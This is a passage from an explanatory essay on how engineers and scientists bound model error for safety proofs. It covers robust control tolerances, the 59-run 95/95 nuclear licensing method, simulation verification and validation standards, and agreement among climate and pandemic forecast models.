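Describing a model's possible errors too narrowly is dangerous. The standard example is a simplified spinning satellite with two control channels. The strength of either channel can vary enormously on its own without making the satellite unstable. But if one channel is 10% too strong while the other is 10% too weak, the satellite becomes unstable. NASA calculates a tolerance of 0.0995, or just under 10%, for this system.

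According to *smart bench*, from the French aerospace research centre ONERA, computing $\mu$ exactly is NP-hard in general. In practice, programs compute an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is safe to use in a proof, and the lower bound comes with a specific error that causes instability. The two are often close. In one NASA example, the tolerance was between 2.213 and 2.217 times the assumed uncertainty, so using the safe bound made the guarantee only slightly more cautious than necessary.

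### Choosing the size of the set from data

*Coarse-ID Control* (Recht, 2018) describes a three-step method. Engineers first fit a rough model to data. They then estimate how far the model may be from the real system, using either prior knowledge or a statistical method such as the bootstrap, which refits the model to many random resamplings of the data to see how much the result varies. Finally, they design a controller that works for every system within that distance of the model.

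The second step is the difficult one. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, note that engineers can attribute any mismatch between model and measurements to random noise, errors in the model's dynamics, or a mixture. An error in the dynamics can make a stable loop unstable, but noise added to a linear model can't, so engineers who attribute the whole mismatch to noise will miss the risk of instability. When the paper appeared, there was no systematic theory for choosing bounds on the noise and the dynamics error, and engineers ran many experiments to separate their effects.

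Smith and Doyle test a chosen set by asking whether any permitted error, together with any permitted noise, could have produced the recorded data. If none could, the data refute the set; otherwise it survives, though a later experiment may still refute it. They consider "model validation" a misleading term because data can only invalidate a model. The calculation is also useful while a machine runs, because a steady rise in the smallest error that explains the data may indicate wear.

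For the cart, a single response that lags by 0.12 seconds refutes the assumption that the delay is at most 0.1 seconds, but a thousand responses within that limit don't confirm it, because the network may be busier tomorrow. Low-frequency tests are particularly uninformative, because a delay of 0.1 seconds changes the response by only 10% at 1 radian per second, compared with more than 100% at 15 radians per second.

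Data collected while a controller is running can hide large errors in a model of the machine. Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, explains that expensive robots always run with their basic controllers switched on, so measurements show only the combined behaviour of robot and controller. Suppose a deviation $x$ becomes $ax + bu$ after one step, and the controller always sets $u = -0.5x$. A machine with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ and a machine with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ both halve the deviation at each step, so no amount of data from this controller can distinguish them. If engineers switch to $u = -1.2x$, the first machine shrinks each deviation to a fifth of its size, while the second makes it grow by 60% per step. A new controller, including one designed by an AI, can therefore expose a model error that years of data from the old controller couldn't reveal.

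### What caution costs

Greater tolerance for errors usually means lower performance, and part of this cost is unavoidable. *Robust Control Past Successes And Future Directions* describes a conserved quantity in feedback design, the Bode integral. Let $|S(\omega)|$ be the factor by which feedback changes disturbances of frequency $\omega$. If the controller and the machine are each stable on their own, and the loop's gain falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, then

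$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = 0.$$

A controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Stronger suppression often increases the amplification at frequencies where the model is less reliable.

One NASA example compares two controllers for a machine that vibrates at 13 radians per second. The first reacts weakly to fast motions, and it stays stable even if the model's figures for the vibration's frequency and damping are both off by about 63%. The second reacts about twice as fast overall and uses a filter tuned to cancel the vibration, but it can become unstable if those figures are off by about 3.7%. The engineers considered errors of up to 20% possible, so only the first controller is acceptable.

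In proofs about long periods, error bounds can grow until nothing can be proved. If a bound grows by 10% at each step, an uncertainty of one millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. Sometimes the real uncertainty grows like this, as it does in weather forecasts, but often only the method of calculation causes the growth. Suppose a program draws an upright square around all the places where a machine could be, and the motion turns that square by 45 degrees at each step. To enclose the turned square, the program needs a new upright square with sides 1.41 times as long. After ten steps the sides are 32 times as long, although the true set of places has only turned. Shapes that turn with the motion avoid this problem but take more computing.

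Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a similar failure in 2010, which they called the freezing robot problem. A person who walks at up to 1.5 m/s may be anywhere within three metres of their starting point after two seconds. In a busy corridor, these areas soon cover every route, so a robot that must avoid them all stands still or takes absurd detours. Trautman and Krause found that better predictions of each person wouldn't solve this, because a dense crowd may leave no free path even if the robot knows exactly where everyone would walk in its absence. People get through such crowds by making room for one another, so Trautman and Krause modelled the robot and the walkers jointly.

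Trautman and colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs in a university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative one. Pessimistic predictions can thus make a robot less safe as well as less useful. But a proof that relies on cooperation is valid only if people really do make way, and somebody looking at a phone may not. (A later section deals with such assumptions about other drivers.)

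### Nuclear licensing and the 59 runs

Nuclear regulators have replaced one way of building caution into safety calculations with another. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor loses cooling water and its fuel heats up. US rules require the metal cladding around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because hotter cladding reacts rapidly with steam and becomes brittle. Operators can't test this by breaking a pipe in a working plant, so they use computer models. From 1974, the rules required pessimistic assumptions in these calculations, such as 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard of the time predicted.

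Together, such assumptions are far more cautious than any one of them suggests. Suppose ten independent unknowns each add a normally distributed error to the temperature, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Setting each unknown at its own 95th percentile gives a temperature about 164 degrees above the average, but the 95th percentile of their sum is only 52 degrees above it. The rectangular sets described earlier are too cautious for a similar reason. A pessimistic value for one quantity can also distort the simulated accident, so operators prepare for a sequence of events that would not occur.

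By 1988, years of experiments had shown that the prescribed calculations greatly overestimated the temperatures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then allowed operators to use best-estimate models if they quantified the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. Its guidance accepted 95% as high enough. This made it possible for operators to run some reactors at higher power.

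Many operators demonstrate the 95% with a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They draw a random value for every uncertain input, run the model, and record the peak temperature. They repeat this 59 times and take the highest peak. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile of the model's results, so the chance that all 59 do is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

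With 58 runs, the chance that every peak falls below the 95th percentile would be just over 5%. With 59 runs it is just under 5%, so the highest peak is at or above the 95th percentile with at least 95% confidence. If that peak is below the 2,200°F limit, the operator can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible results are below the limit. Engineers call this a 95/95 statement. It requires 59 runs whether the model has five uncertain inputs or fifty, and whatever the distribution of the results.

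The highest peak from 59 runs is itself a cautious figure, since on average it lies above the 98th percentile. An operator who can do 93 runs can use the second highest peak instead, with the same confidence. That confidence is lost if the operator repeats the test until it passes. A design whose 95th percentile is just above the limit has a less than 5% chance of passing a single set of 59 runs, but about a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten sets.

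The 95/95 statement is about the model and the chosen input distributions. If the model leaves out a way for the cladding to fail, all 59 runs leave it out too. The old assumptions offered some accidental protection against such omissions, because a margin that is too large for the known errors may also cover an unknown one. The best-estimate method removes part of that margin, so it is only as good as the experiments that support the model. (The next section covers how engineers judge simulations.)

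### Ways to recover usefulness

Narrowing the task is often the easiest way to make a cautious guarantee useful. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so halving the cart's top speed cuts the distance it needs to stop on a wet floor to a quarter. A speed limit makes the pessimistic model practical to use, but each trip takes longer, and the proof must also cover whatever enforces the limit.

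A more detailed model allows more speed for the same task. If engineers can measure the vibration in the NASA example to within 3%, they can use the faster controller. This requires a harder calculation and measurements that they have to repeat as the machine ages. The guarantee also becomes more fragile, because it depends on details that didn't matter before.

Better sensing lets a controller be cautious only when conditions require it. A new measurement shrinks an error bound that has been growing. Halving the delay in the charging loop doubles the permitted gain. A moisture sensor would let the cart brake later on a dry floor than on a wet one. But the proof must then include a model of the sensor and its faults.

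Engineers can also leave the fast controller unproved and rely on a monitor and a verified fallback, as described earlier. But the monitor must switch to the fallback while it can still succeed under the pessimistic model. Even on dry days, the cart must start braking as early as a wet floor would require, so it is still cautious near hazards. This approach also works only if a safe fallback exists. A cart can stop, while an aircraft needs a fallback controller that can keep it flying and land it.

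## How do engineers decide that a simulation can be relied on?

Before relying on a simulation, engineers verify it, validate it, and quantify its uncertainty. Verification here means numerical verification, which is different from formal verification. It checks that the program solves its equations correctly, but a program can pass this check while solving the wrong equations. Validation compares the program's results with measurements. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the results could be because of what the engineers don't know exactly.

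### Checking the program

Most equations that engineers simulate have no known exact solution to compare a program's results with. Engineers work around this with the method of manufactured solutions, in which they choose a solution first and then change the problem to fit it.

Suppose a program solves $v' = -kv$, which describes a cart slowing down under drag. An engineer picks an arbitrary answer, such as $v = \sin t$. Substituting it into the equation gives $\cos t$ on the left and $-k\sin t$ on the right. Adding $\cos t + k\sin t$ to the right-hand side makes the two sides equal, so the program should reproduce $\sin t$ when it solves the modified equation. No real cart rocks back and forth under drag, but the program treats the equation the same way whether or not it describes anything real. This equation is easy to solve exactly, but the method also works for equations that nobody can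 solve exactly.

Programs of this kind only approximate the solution, in small time steps or on a grid of small cells, so the engineer checks how fast the error shrinks as the steps or cells get smaller. A second-order method should cut the error to a quarter each time the steps are halved. If a programmer has typed the drag term as $+kv$ instead of $-kv$, the error won't shrink towards zero. The test misses mistakes that only make the program slow, and it can't detect that drag on a real cart follows a different law from the one in the program.

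A correct program still makes a numerical error in each result, and engineers estimate this by refining the grid. Suppose a simulation of the warehouse cart's tyres on a wet floor predicts a deceleration of 1.16 m/s² on a coarse grid, 1.04 on a grid twice as fine, and 1.01 on one twice as fine again. The result changed by 0.12 and then by 0.03. The formula in MDO Lab's *Grid Refinement Study* gives the observed order of convergence:

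$$\hat p = \frac{\ln(0.12/0.03)}{\ln 2} = 2.$$

The error therefore falls by a factor of $2^2 = 4$ with each refinement. If this continues, further refinements will change the result by a total of $0.03/(2^2-1) = 0.01$, and an infinitely fine grid would give 1.00. This calculation is called Richardson extrapolation. Phillips and Roy (2014) warn that it is accurate only when the grids are already fine enough for the error to shrink at a steady rate. A fourth grid would be a good check, since it should give 1.0025.

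### Comparing the result with a measurement

Suppose engineers now measure a deceleration of 1.05. The middle grid gave 1.04, so it looks more accurate than the finest one. Engineers who had stopped at the middle grid would have thought the model almost perfect, even though a numerical error of +0.04 was offsetting most of a larger error in the physics. In the handbook to its simulation standard, NASA (2026) calls it highly risky to validate a model before verifying it, partly because engineers may blame the wrong cause for a mismatch or miss an error altogether.

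A standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), known as V&V 20, sets out how to make the comparison. Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, splits the difference between the simulation $S$ and the data $D$ into four errors:

$$E = S - D = \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_{\text{num}} - \delta_D.$$

The first is the error in the model's physics, which is what the engineers want to know. The others come from inexact inputs such as the depth of the water, from the numerical solution, and from the measurement. Nobody knows these three exactly, but engineers can estimate a standard uncertainty for each. If those are 0.02 for the inputs, 0.01 for the numerical solution and 0.02 for the measurement, and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

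$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.02^2} = 0.03.$$

Here $E = 1.01 - 1.05 = -0.04$, so the model error lies between about −0.07 and −0.01. The simulated tyre grips slightly less than the real one, which is the safe direction of error for a proof about braking.

But a standard uncertainty is one standard deviation, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, that interval contains the model error only about two-thirds of the time. The worked example in ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) doubles $u_{\text{val}}$ for 95% confidence. The interval then runs from −0.10 to +0.02, so the model may still overstate the grip.

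Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the procedure estimates the model error rather than passing or failing the model. This is sensible, because a model can easily pass when the measurements are imprecise. If the measurement had an uncertainty of 0.20, the simulation and the data would agree within their error bars, but the 95% interval for the model error would run from −0.44 to +0.36.

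When a quantity varies from run to run, a single difference between simulated and measured results isn't enough, so slides from Sandia National Laboratories describe an area metric, which is the area between the cumulative distribution curves of the two sets of results. If every simulated stopping distance is 10 centimetres too long, the area is 10 centimetres. The area is also above zero if the simulation gets the average right but the spread too small, an error that matters for safety because the simulation then misses the rare long stops.

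### Chance and ignorance

ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) follows a simple example through to a decision. A launcher throws a ball at 50 m/s, and a model predicts how far it flies. The engineers draw random values for the launch speed, the angle, the air density and the drag coefficient, and run the model 10,000 times. The predicted range averages 86.6 metres, with a standard deviation of 5.9 metres, and the time steps add a numerical uncertainty of 2.8 metres. Ten real launches average 80.3 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.0 metres.

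Intervals of two standard deviations around the two averages easily overlap, but the model still fails its requirement to predict the range to within 7 metres. Combining the uncertainties and adding the 6.35-metre bias gives an error bound of about 13 metres. ASME proposes measuring the drag better and shortening the time steps, then looking at the bias again. By ASME's formula, meeting its targets for drag and time steps would still leave a bound of about 10 metres, so the bias has to shrink as well.

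The example treats all four inputs as random, but they are uncertain in different ways. The launch speed differs from shot to shot, while the drag coefficient is closer to a fixed number that nobody knows exactly. In its standard for models and simulations, NASA (2024) calls the first kind aleatory and the second epistemic. More knowledge can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatory uncertainty stays the same unless someone changes the system.

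A single probability doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from random variation or from lack of knowledge, as with Ellsberg's urns. If there is a 1% chance that a batch of tyres is too hard, either all the stops with that batch will be too long or none will.

Engineers can separate chance from ignorance by using probabilities for chance and plain ranges for ignorance. This produces a band of possible distributions called a probability box, which is another name for a credal set. In a 2014 Sandia exercise about storage tanks, a team that included Patil (2016) used this method, found that the probability of failure could be as high as 0.0034, and judged the tanks unsafe.

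### When expert teams get the same problem

In a blind prediction exercise, teams submit their answers before they see the measurements, so they can't adjust their models to fit. Sandia has run several on ductile fracture, in which metal stretches before it tears. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* describes the first, in which thirteen teams used methods ranging from simple engineering calculations to elaborate simulations at several scales. It reports "a striking lack of consistency" in their predictions.

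Fourteen teams entered the second challenge, and three laboratories independently measured the outcome. Boyce and colleagues (2016) trace some of the errors to how teams represented the forces and supports at the edges of the part, to heat released under fast loading, and to the difficulty of calibrating a model with limited data. Teams generally did better in the third challenge, which involved a 3D-printed steel bar with holes and internal cavities. *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* takes this as a sign that the models were maturing and that teams had learned from the earlier rounds, though the rounds can be compared only loosely because each posed a different problem.

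In 2013, NASA's Langley Research Center invited more than 100 experts to take part in an exercise on handling uncertainty, and eleven groups accepted (NASA, 2017). They approached the same problem in quite different ways, from Bayesian statistics to robust design. In a successor exercise, *The NASA and DNV Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Agrell, Crespo and colleagues, 2025), teams must choose a good design when uncertainty comes from both chance and ignorance.

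The fracture results are a warning for anyone who builds a world model. Each team makes dozens of choices that another competent team would make differently, and $u_{\text{val}}$ contains no term for them. The validation of one team's model does test that team's choices, but only under the conditions of the experiment. (The next section discusses what agreement between models is worth.)

### How much evidence is enough?

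A rough simulation may be good enough for choosing the colour of a heat shield but not for deciding whether the shield will survive. NASA's standard therefore grades each use of a model by the consequence of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic, and by the model's influence on that decision. Influence is lowest when there are ample tests of the real system and highest, or "controlling", when the model is the only information available. If an error could be catastrophic, the full standard applies once the model has at least moderate influence. There is no strong reason to apply it when the consequences are negligible, however much the decision depends on the model.

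ASME's V&V 40, written for medical devices, follows the same principle. ASME (2026) describes it as matching the credibility of a model to how heavily a decision relies on it and what happens if the decision is wrong. A worked example published in 2026 applies it to the metal tray in an artificial knee, where a simulation picks out the worst-case size for fatigue testing. (Simulators of the body itself come up in a later section.)

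NASA grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on several factors, including the origin of the data, verification, validation and independent review. It advises against combining the grades, since excellent paperwork can't make up for missing tests. For validation, the grades look like this, with the cart as an illustration:

| Level | Evidence NASA asks for | Example for the tyre simulation |
|---|---|---|
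| 0 | Insufficient | Nobody has checked it |
| 1 | The concept suits the problem | Tyre engineers agree on which effects to include |
| 2 | Some important results match a similar system | Tests with another make of cart |
| 3 | All important results match the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range | Tests of this cart in a hall with a wet floor |
| 4 | All results match the real system in its operating environment, over its full range | Tests of this cart in the warehouse at every speed, load and wetness it will meet |

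NASA's handbook gives one case that reaches Level 4, a model of how shadows reduce the current from the space station's solar panels, which matched readings and video from orbit. That level will be hard to reach for most world models used in safety proofs. People often want a proof because they can't test the dangerous cases, and then the model's influence is high but there is little evidence for it.

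### Outside the tested range

The ASME V&V 20 standard estimates a simulation's error only under the conditions of the experiment. Accuracy under any other conditions, even between two tested points, is left to engineering judgement and is outside the standard's scope (Hills 2010, *Overview of ASME V&V 20-2009 standard for verification and validation*).

NASA calls the region that encloses the successful tests the domain of validation. Ideally, engineers use a model only inside this domain, but NASA's handbook acknowledges that exploration often takes them outside it. In the handbook's example, a model that treats air as a perfect gas works well at speeds up to somewhat above the speed of sound, but may fail for a capsule entering a planet's atmosphere, where the gas gets hot enough to behave differently.

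Even inside the domain, tests can be sparse. Testing every combination of three values for each of ten inputs takes 59,049 experiments, so most of the domain usually lies far from any test.

Engineers want to estimate the error at untested points. In *Estimating Modeling Errors at an Application Point Using Regression*, Peltier, Ghia and colleagues describe a method being developed as a supplement to V&V 20. It takes the upper and lower limits of the model error at each tested point, fits a trend to each set of limits, and extends the trends to the new conditions, with an extra allowance for the uncertainty of the fit. The US National Academies note that the statistical discrepancy terms described earlier can also produce predictions where there are no data.

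Both approaches assume that the error changes in a regular way. Suppose engineers test the tyre simulation on wet floors at 20, 15, 10 and 5°C and find a small, steady error. Extrapolating would give a small error at −5°C too, but at that temperature the water is ice. This change can't be predicted from the measurements, and the engineers avoid the mistake only because they know that water freezes.

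### AI surrogates and digital twins

A surrogate is a fast substitute for a slow simulation, often a neural network trained on that simulation's results. The 2026 revision of NASA's handbook, which adds guidance on AI models, says that a surrogate inherits all the assumptions and limits of the original simulation and adds its own. A network trained on the tyre simulation could reproduce the simulation's value of 1.01 exactly and still be 0.04 below the measured value.

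NASA holds machine-learned surrogates used in critical decisions to the same credibility and risk assessments as other models. Developers should show that they have enough training data, that it includes abnormal conditions, and that it isn't so clean that the network fails on noisy inputs. They should also keep some of the measurements out of training, because a network can fit the data it has seen and do badly elsewhere. The handbook points out that many "open" AI models come without their training data, which may make them difficult or impossible to evaluate. (A later section reports how neural simulators perform in tests.)

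A digital twin is a simulation of one particular machine that keeps adjusting to the machine's sensor data. Engineers have less guidance specific to digital twins. ASME's March 2026 list of standards has none devoted to them, though a 2025 guide, VVUQ 50.1, covers models from first requirements to retirement, and another, VVUQ 60.1, helps companies choose simulation software. A twin may change every day, but the evidence for it concerns the version that engineers tested. NASA's general advice is to repeat tests after changes to a model and to extend its domain of validation when new operating data support this. For a twin, that testing would have to be largely automatic.

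### What a safety proof can borrow

The error interval is probably the most useful thing to borrow. Suppose the tyre simulation predicts a deceleration of 1.10 on another floor, within the tested range and with similar uncertainties. Engineers can subtract the 0.02 by which the model may overstate the grip, and about 0.045 for the inputs and the grid. The world model would then allow any deceleration down to about 1.03. The proof can state the domain of validation as an explicit assumption, and a runtime monitor can check that the floor's temperature and wetness stay inside it. NASA's standard also recommends recording which physical effects the uncertainty analysis left out, and reporting dissenting opinions to whoever makes the decision. A safety proof could include both with little extra work.

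But the 1.03 figure comes from 95% intervals, so a proof that uses it as a firm minimum treats cases outside those intervals as impossible.

Simulation engineers have never claimed to rule such cases out. NASA's handbook describes all models as necessarily imperfect, and V&V 20 provides an estimate for one quantity at one tested point. A proof about the cart requires the bound to hold at every speed, load and temperature that the world model allows, including those nobody has tested.

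## What does agreement among scientific models and their reviewers show?

Scientists trust many models they know to be false. Physicists calculate with planes that have no friction, and geneticists with infinite populations. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. The warehouse cart's model also contains idealisations, since it treats the cart as a point that brakes at a constant rate. So trusting a model can't mean believing it is true. When scientists can't test a model directly, they often rely on agreement instead, either between several models that give the same answer or between several experts who approve of the same model.

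### Why nobody can prove a model of nature true

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Formal and numerical verification both attempt less than this. The paper was about models of groundwater and buried nuclear waste, on which governments were basing safety decisions.

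They argue that one can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated terms can interfere. Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because their mother has died. The statement described the speaker's intentions correctly but was incomplete. Models of nature are incomplete in the same way, because they depend on partial measurements and on assumptions that may not hold at a new site.

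A model that matches the data may still be wrong. A writer who stays home to work when it rains may also do so in good weather, so finding them at home doesn't show that it is raining. Several different models can fit the same measurements, and two mistakes in one model can cancel out without anyone noticing. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that re-examined groundwater models years later. None of the models had made accurate predictions, though such models often fit past data well. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in ways they didn't foresee.

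They conclude that data can only partially support a model, and that models are mainly useful for guiding further research. If models could do no more than that, a safety proof about a natural system would be worth very little.

### Adequate for what?

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks that evidence can support the claim that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker considers even "partial support for the model" the wrong description, since modellers usually know from the start that some of the model's assumptions are false. In the stronger of Parker's two definitions, a model is adequate if people who use it in a given way, in given circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose.

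Adequacy therefore depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how the model represents its target. Parker's example is a storm surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether water will pass a danger level within 48 hours. The model may be adequate for them in today's climate but not in a different one. A simplification that is harmless with one method of estimating the starting conditions can also ruin the predictions with another, by amplifying that method's errors.

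This is a better question to ask about a world model than whether it is true. A proof about the cart's brakes can safely leave out air resistance, which only helps the cart to stop, but it can't safely assume new brake pads. Safety proofs also place unusually high demands on a model. Parker points out that a model can be adequate for prediction even if it contains large errors, as long as they mostly cancel. But a proof covers every combination of conditions that the model allows, including those in which the errors add up.

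The most direct way to test whether a model is adequate is to try it on a sample of its intended uses. That would be dangerous for a model of how radioactive material spreads after a reactor breach. Scientists can test such a model on other materials in other places, but as Parker says, success on flat ground is only weak evidence that the model will work around a reactor on hilly land.

Oreskes and colleagues had already seen a difficulty with this approach. Some modellers of the planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada called a model adequate if it could be used to show compliance with federal regulations, but this test doesn't establish whether the regulations themselves were adequate.

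### Independent lies

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins suggested a way to learn from models that are all false. If several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call the method robustness analysis.

A standard example concerns $V$ prey and $P$ predators:

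$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP.$$

Prey multiply at a rate $r$, predators die at a rate $m$, $a$ describes how often predators catch prey, and $b$ describes how much they gain from it. The prey population averages $V = m/ab$ and the predator population averages $P = r/a$. A poison that kills both at a rate $\delta$ lowers $r$ to $r-\delta$ and raises $m$ to $m+\delta$, so there are more prey on average and fewer predators. If $r$ and $m$ are both 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, prey rise by 20% and predators fall by 20%. A farmer who sprays an insect pest may therefore end up with more of it.

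The model assumes that the prey never run short of food. A second model that limits their food gives the same rise in prey and an even larger fall in predators, so the result doesn't depend on that assumption. Michael Weisberg, who analysed the method in 2006, recommends looking next for the shared structure that produces the result. Here, that structure is the way each population depends on the other. If a real population has this structure and nothing else interferes, a general poison will favour the prey. Only fieldwork can show whether a given population has it.

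Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not in itself evidence about the world. A result that all the models imply is true if one of them is known to be true, but if all of them are false, it may come from a shared mistake. Weisberg largely accepts this, because his version leaves the shared structure to be tested separately.

A proof that covers a set of models is a kind of robustness analysis in which the shared result is safety. Like other robustness analyses, it relies on at least one model in the set being right. Adding rival models makes that more likely, but only if the rivals really differ.

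### Ten models that count as three

There is a simple formula for how much sharing matters. Suppose $n$ models have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The average of all $n$ is then as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. If ten models share enough code and data to give $\rho = 0.3$, they count as 2.7. A hundred such models count as 3.3, and no number of them can count as more than $1/\rho$, which is also about 3.3. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 climate models were worth between 7.5 and 9 independent ones.

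Teams that work separately don't necessarily make independent errors. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Although the programs shared no code, they failed on the same cases far more often than independent programs would have, because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody.

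### The climate models that ran too hot

Climate scientists have probably done more than anyone else to organise comparisons of models. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres around the world run the same experiments with the same inputs, such as past greenhouse gas levels and volcanic eruptions. Scientists can then see where the models differ, and can use simulations of recent history to compare each model with observations (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*).

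For years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) mostly averaged the models' results and treated their spread as the uncertainty. Critics call this "model democracy" because every model counts equally. The method gave reasonable answers largely because the models' range happened to match the range that other evidence supported.

The two ranges diverged in the sixth phase. Equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was above 5°C in 18% of the new models. A review of past temperatures, ancient climates and physical processes had found it very likely to be between 2.2 and 4.9°C. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues described this mismatch in *Nature* in 2022 and in a longer summary, Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022). Studies also found that the hottest models reproduced past temperatures poorly.

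The IPCC responded by weighting models according to how well they matched past temperatures and combining the result with a simple model tuned to the other evidence. Its projections showed 15% to 29% less warming by 2100 than the models' unweighted average. But it published only global figures, so anyone studying local rainfall or heatwaves still had to use the original models.

Hausfather and colleagues offered these researchers two options. The first was to drop every model whose transient climate response (the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year) lay outside 1.4 to 2.2°C, which removed 40% of the models. The second was to keep all the models but compare them at the same level of warming instead of the same date. Hausfather and colleagues also wanted to keep the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. The conference paper *When is a model inadequate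 for a purpose?* (2022) presents the episode as an example of Parker's approach, because scientists excluded some models when estimating warming but not when estimating certain other variables. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues disagreed with the exclusions in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (2022).

### When the reviewers share a mistake

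Later evidence makes the screen look less reliable. Satellites measure how much more energy the Earth absorbs from the sun than it sends back into space. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, compared the models with these measurements for 2001 to 2023. They found that the low-sensitivity models failed, with every model at 2.93°C or less falling outside the observed range.

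*Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) puts the transient response at 1.9 to 2.6°C. The 2022 screen would exclude a model with a response of 2.4°C, which is inside this range, and keep one with a response of 1.6°C, which is below it.

Virtually all the earlier estimates based on past temperatures had excluded the fastest-warming models. These estimates were published separately but shared a source of error, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. They relied on much the same few decades of temperatures, and Gyuleva and colleagues calculate that natural variations in the oceans had held down the warming in those decades.

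The new range could also be wrong. Studies of this kind plot each model's past trend against its future warming, fit a line through the points, and read off the future warming that corresponds to the observed trend. If all the models misrepresent the trend in the same way, the estimate will be wrong even if the points fit the line closely. Gyuleva and colleagues assume that some of the mismatch between the simulated and real Pacific is natural variation. If that part is instead a systematic error in the models, the temperature-based estimates are largely invalid.

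There is already one sign of a shared error. Myhre and colleagues found that the satellite trend in absorbed sunlight, per degree of warming, was larger than in any of the sixth-phase models. If a world model had taken the spread of these models as the set of possible behaviours, the real Earth would have been outside that set, and a proof that covered every model would not have applied to it.

The accuracy of climate models' past predictions is better evidence for them than their agreement with one another. Schmidt and Hausfather write in *Hot models and assessed warming* that past models have generally predicted temperatures well in the years after the models were published.

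The seventh phase is now under way, with more than 30 centres expected to take part. By November 2026, scientists were discussing results from the first submitted data at a seminar, EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026). Centres must now document their models in a standard form, and a shared tool compares each model with observations as soon as its data appear. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes a parallel project that compares AI models of weather and climate. But *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that model democracy persists despite growing evidence against equal weights. One reason may be that there is no obvious replacement, since the ranking of the models changes with the variable.

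### What scoring showed in the pandemic

Epidemic forecasters can check their predictions within weeks, whereas climate modellers have to wait decades. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week, combined them into an ensemble, and scored all the forecasts against what happened.

The teams submitted ranges as well as single numbers. If a range from $l$ to $u$ should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, its score is its width plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which $y$ falls outside it. Lower scores are better, so the rule discourages both overconfidence and vagueness. Suppose one team gives a 90% range of 100 to 200 deaths and a more cautious team gives 80 to 220. If there are 210 deaths, the first team scores $100 + 20 \times 10 = 300$ and the second scores 140. If there are 150 deaths, the first team scores 100 and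 the second still scores 140.

In 2022, Estee Cramer and colleagues published the results for deaths. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecaster, and a third of the 27 individual models they evaluated did no better than a naive baseline. Errors in forecasts 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as in forecasts one week ahead.

Forecasts of cases were less reassuring. Velma Lopez and colleagues reported in 2024 that the ensembles again did better than other approaches. But while cases were climbing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasters' 95% ranges contained the true number less than half the time. Averaging removes errors that teams don't share, but most teams probably made the same error at the start of a wave.

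### Model-land and the fish pond

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith (2019) call the imaginary place where all of a model's assumptions hold "model-land". In model-land, one can calculate exact probabilities and find the best policy, but neither need apply in reality. Thompson and Smith describe two ways to judge whether a model's results do apply. One is to compare its predictions with new observations repeatedly, as weather forecasters do. The other is to have experts judge how far the model can be trusted, which is the only option when the prediction is about conditions that have never occurred. A safety proof is certain only in model-land, and applying it to rare disasters has to rely on expert judgment.

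A dispute about small errors in equations shows what may go wrong on the way. In 2014 Roman Frigg, Smith and two colleagues imagined a pond of fish. If $x$ is how full the pond is, from 0 to 1, the model says that it will next be $y = 4x(1-x)$. The true rule differs slightly and can be written as

$$y - 0.02\,y(1-y).$$

The model's prediction and the true level never differ by more than 0.005 after one step. But if the pond starts 30% full, the model's prediction after ten steps is 4%, while the true level is 35%.

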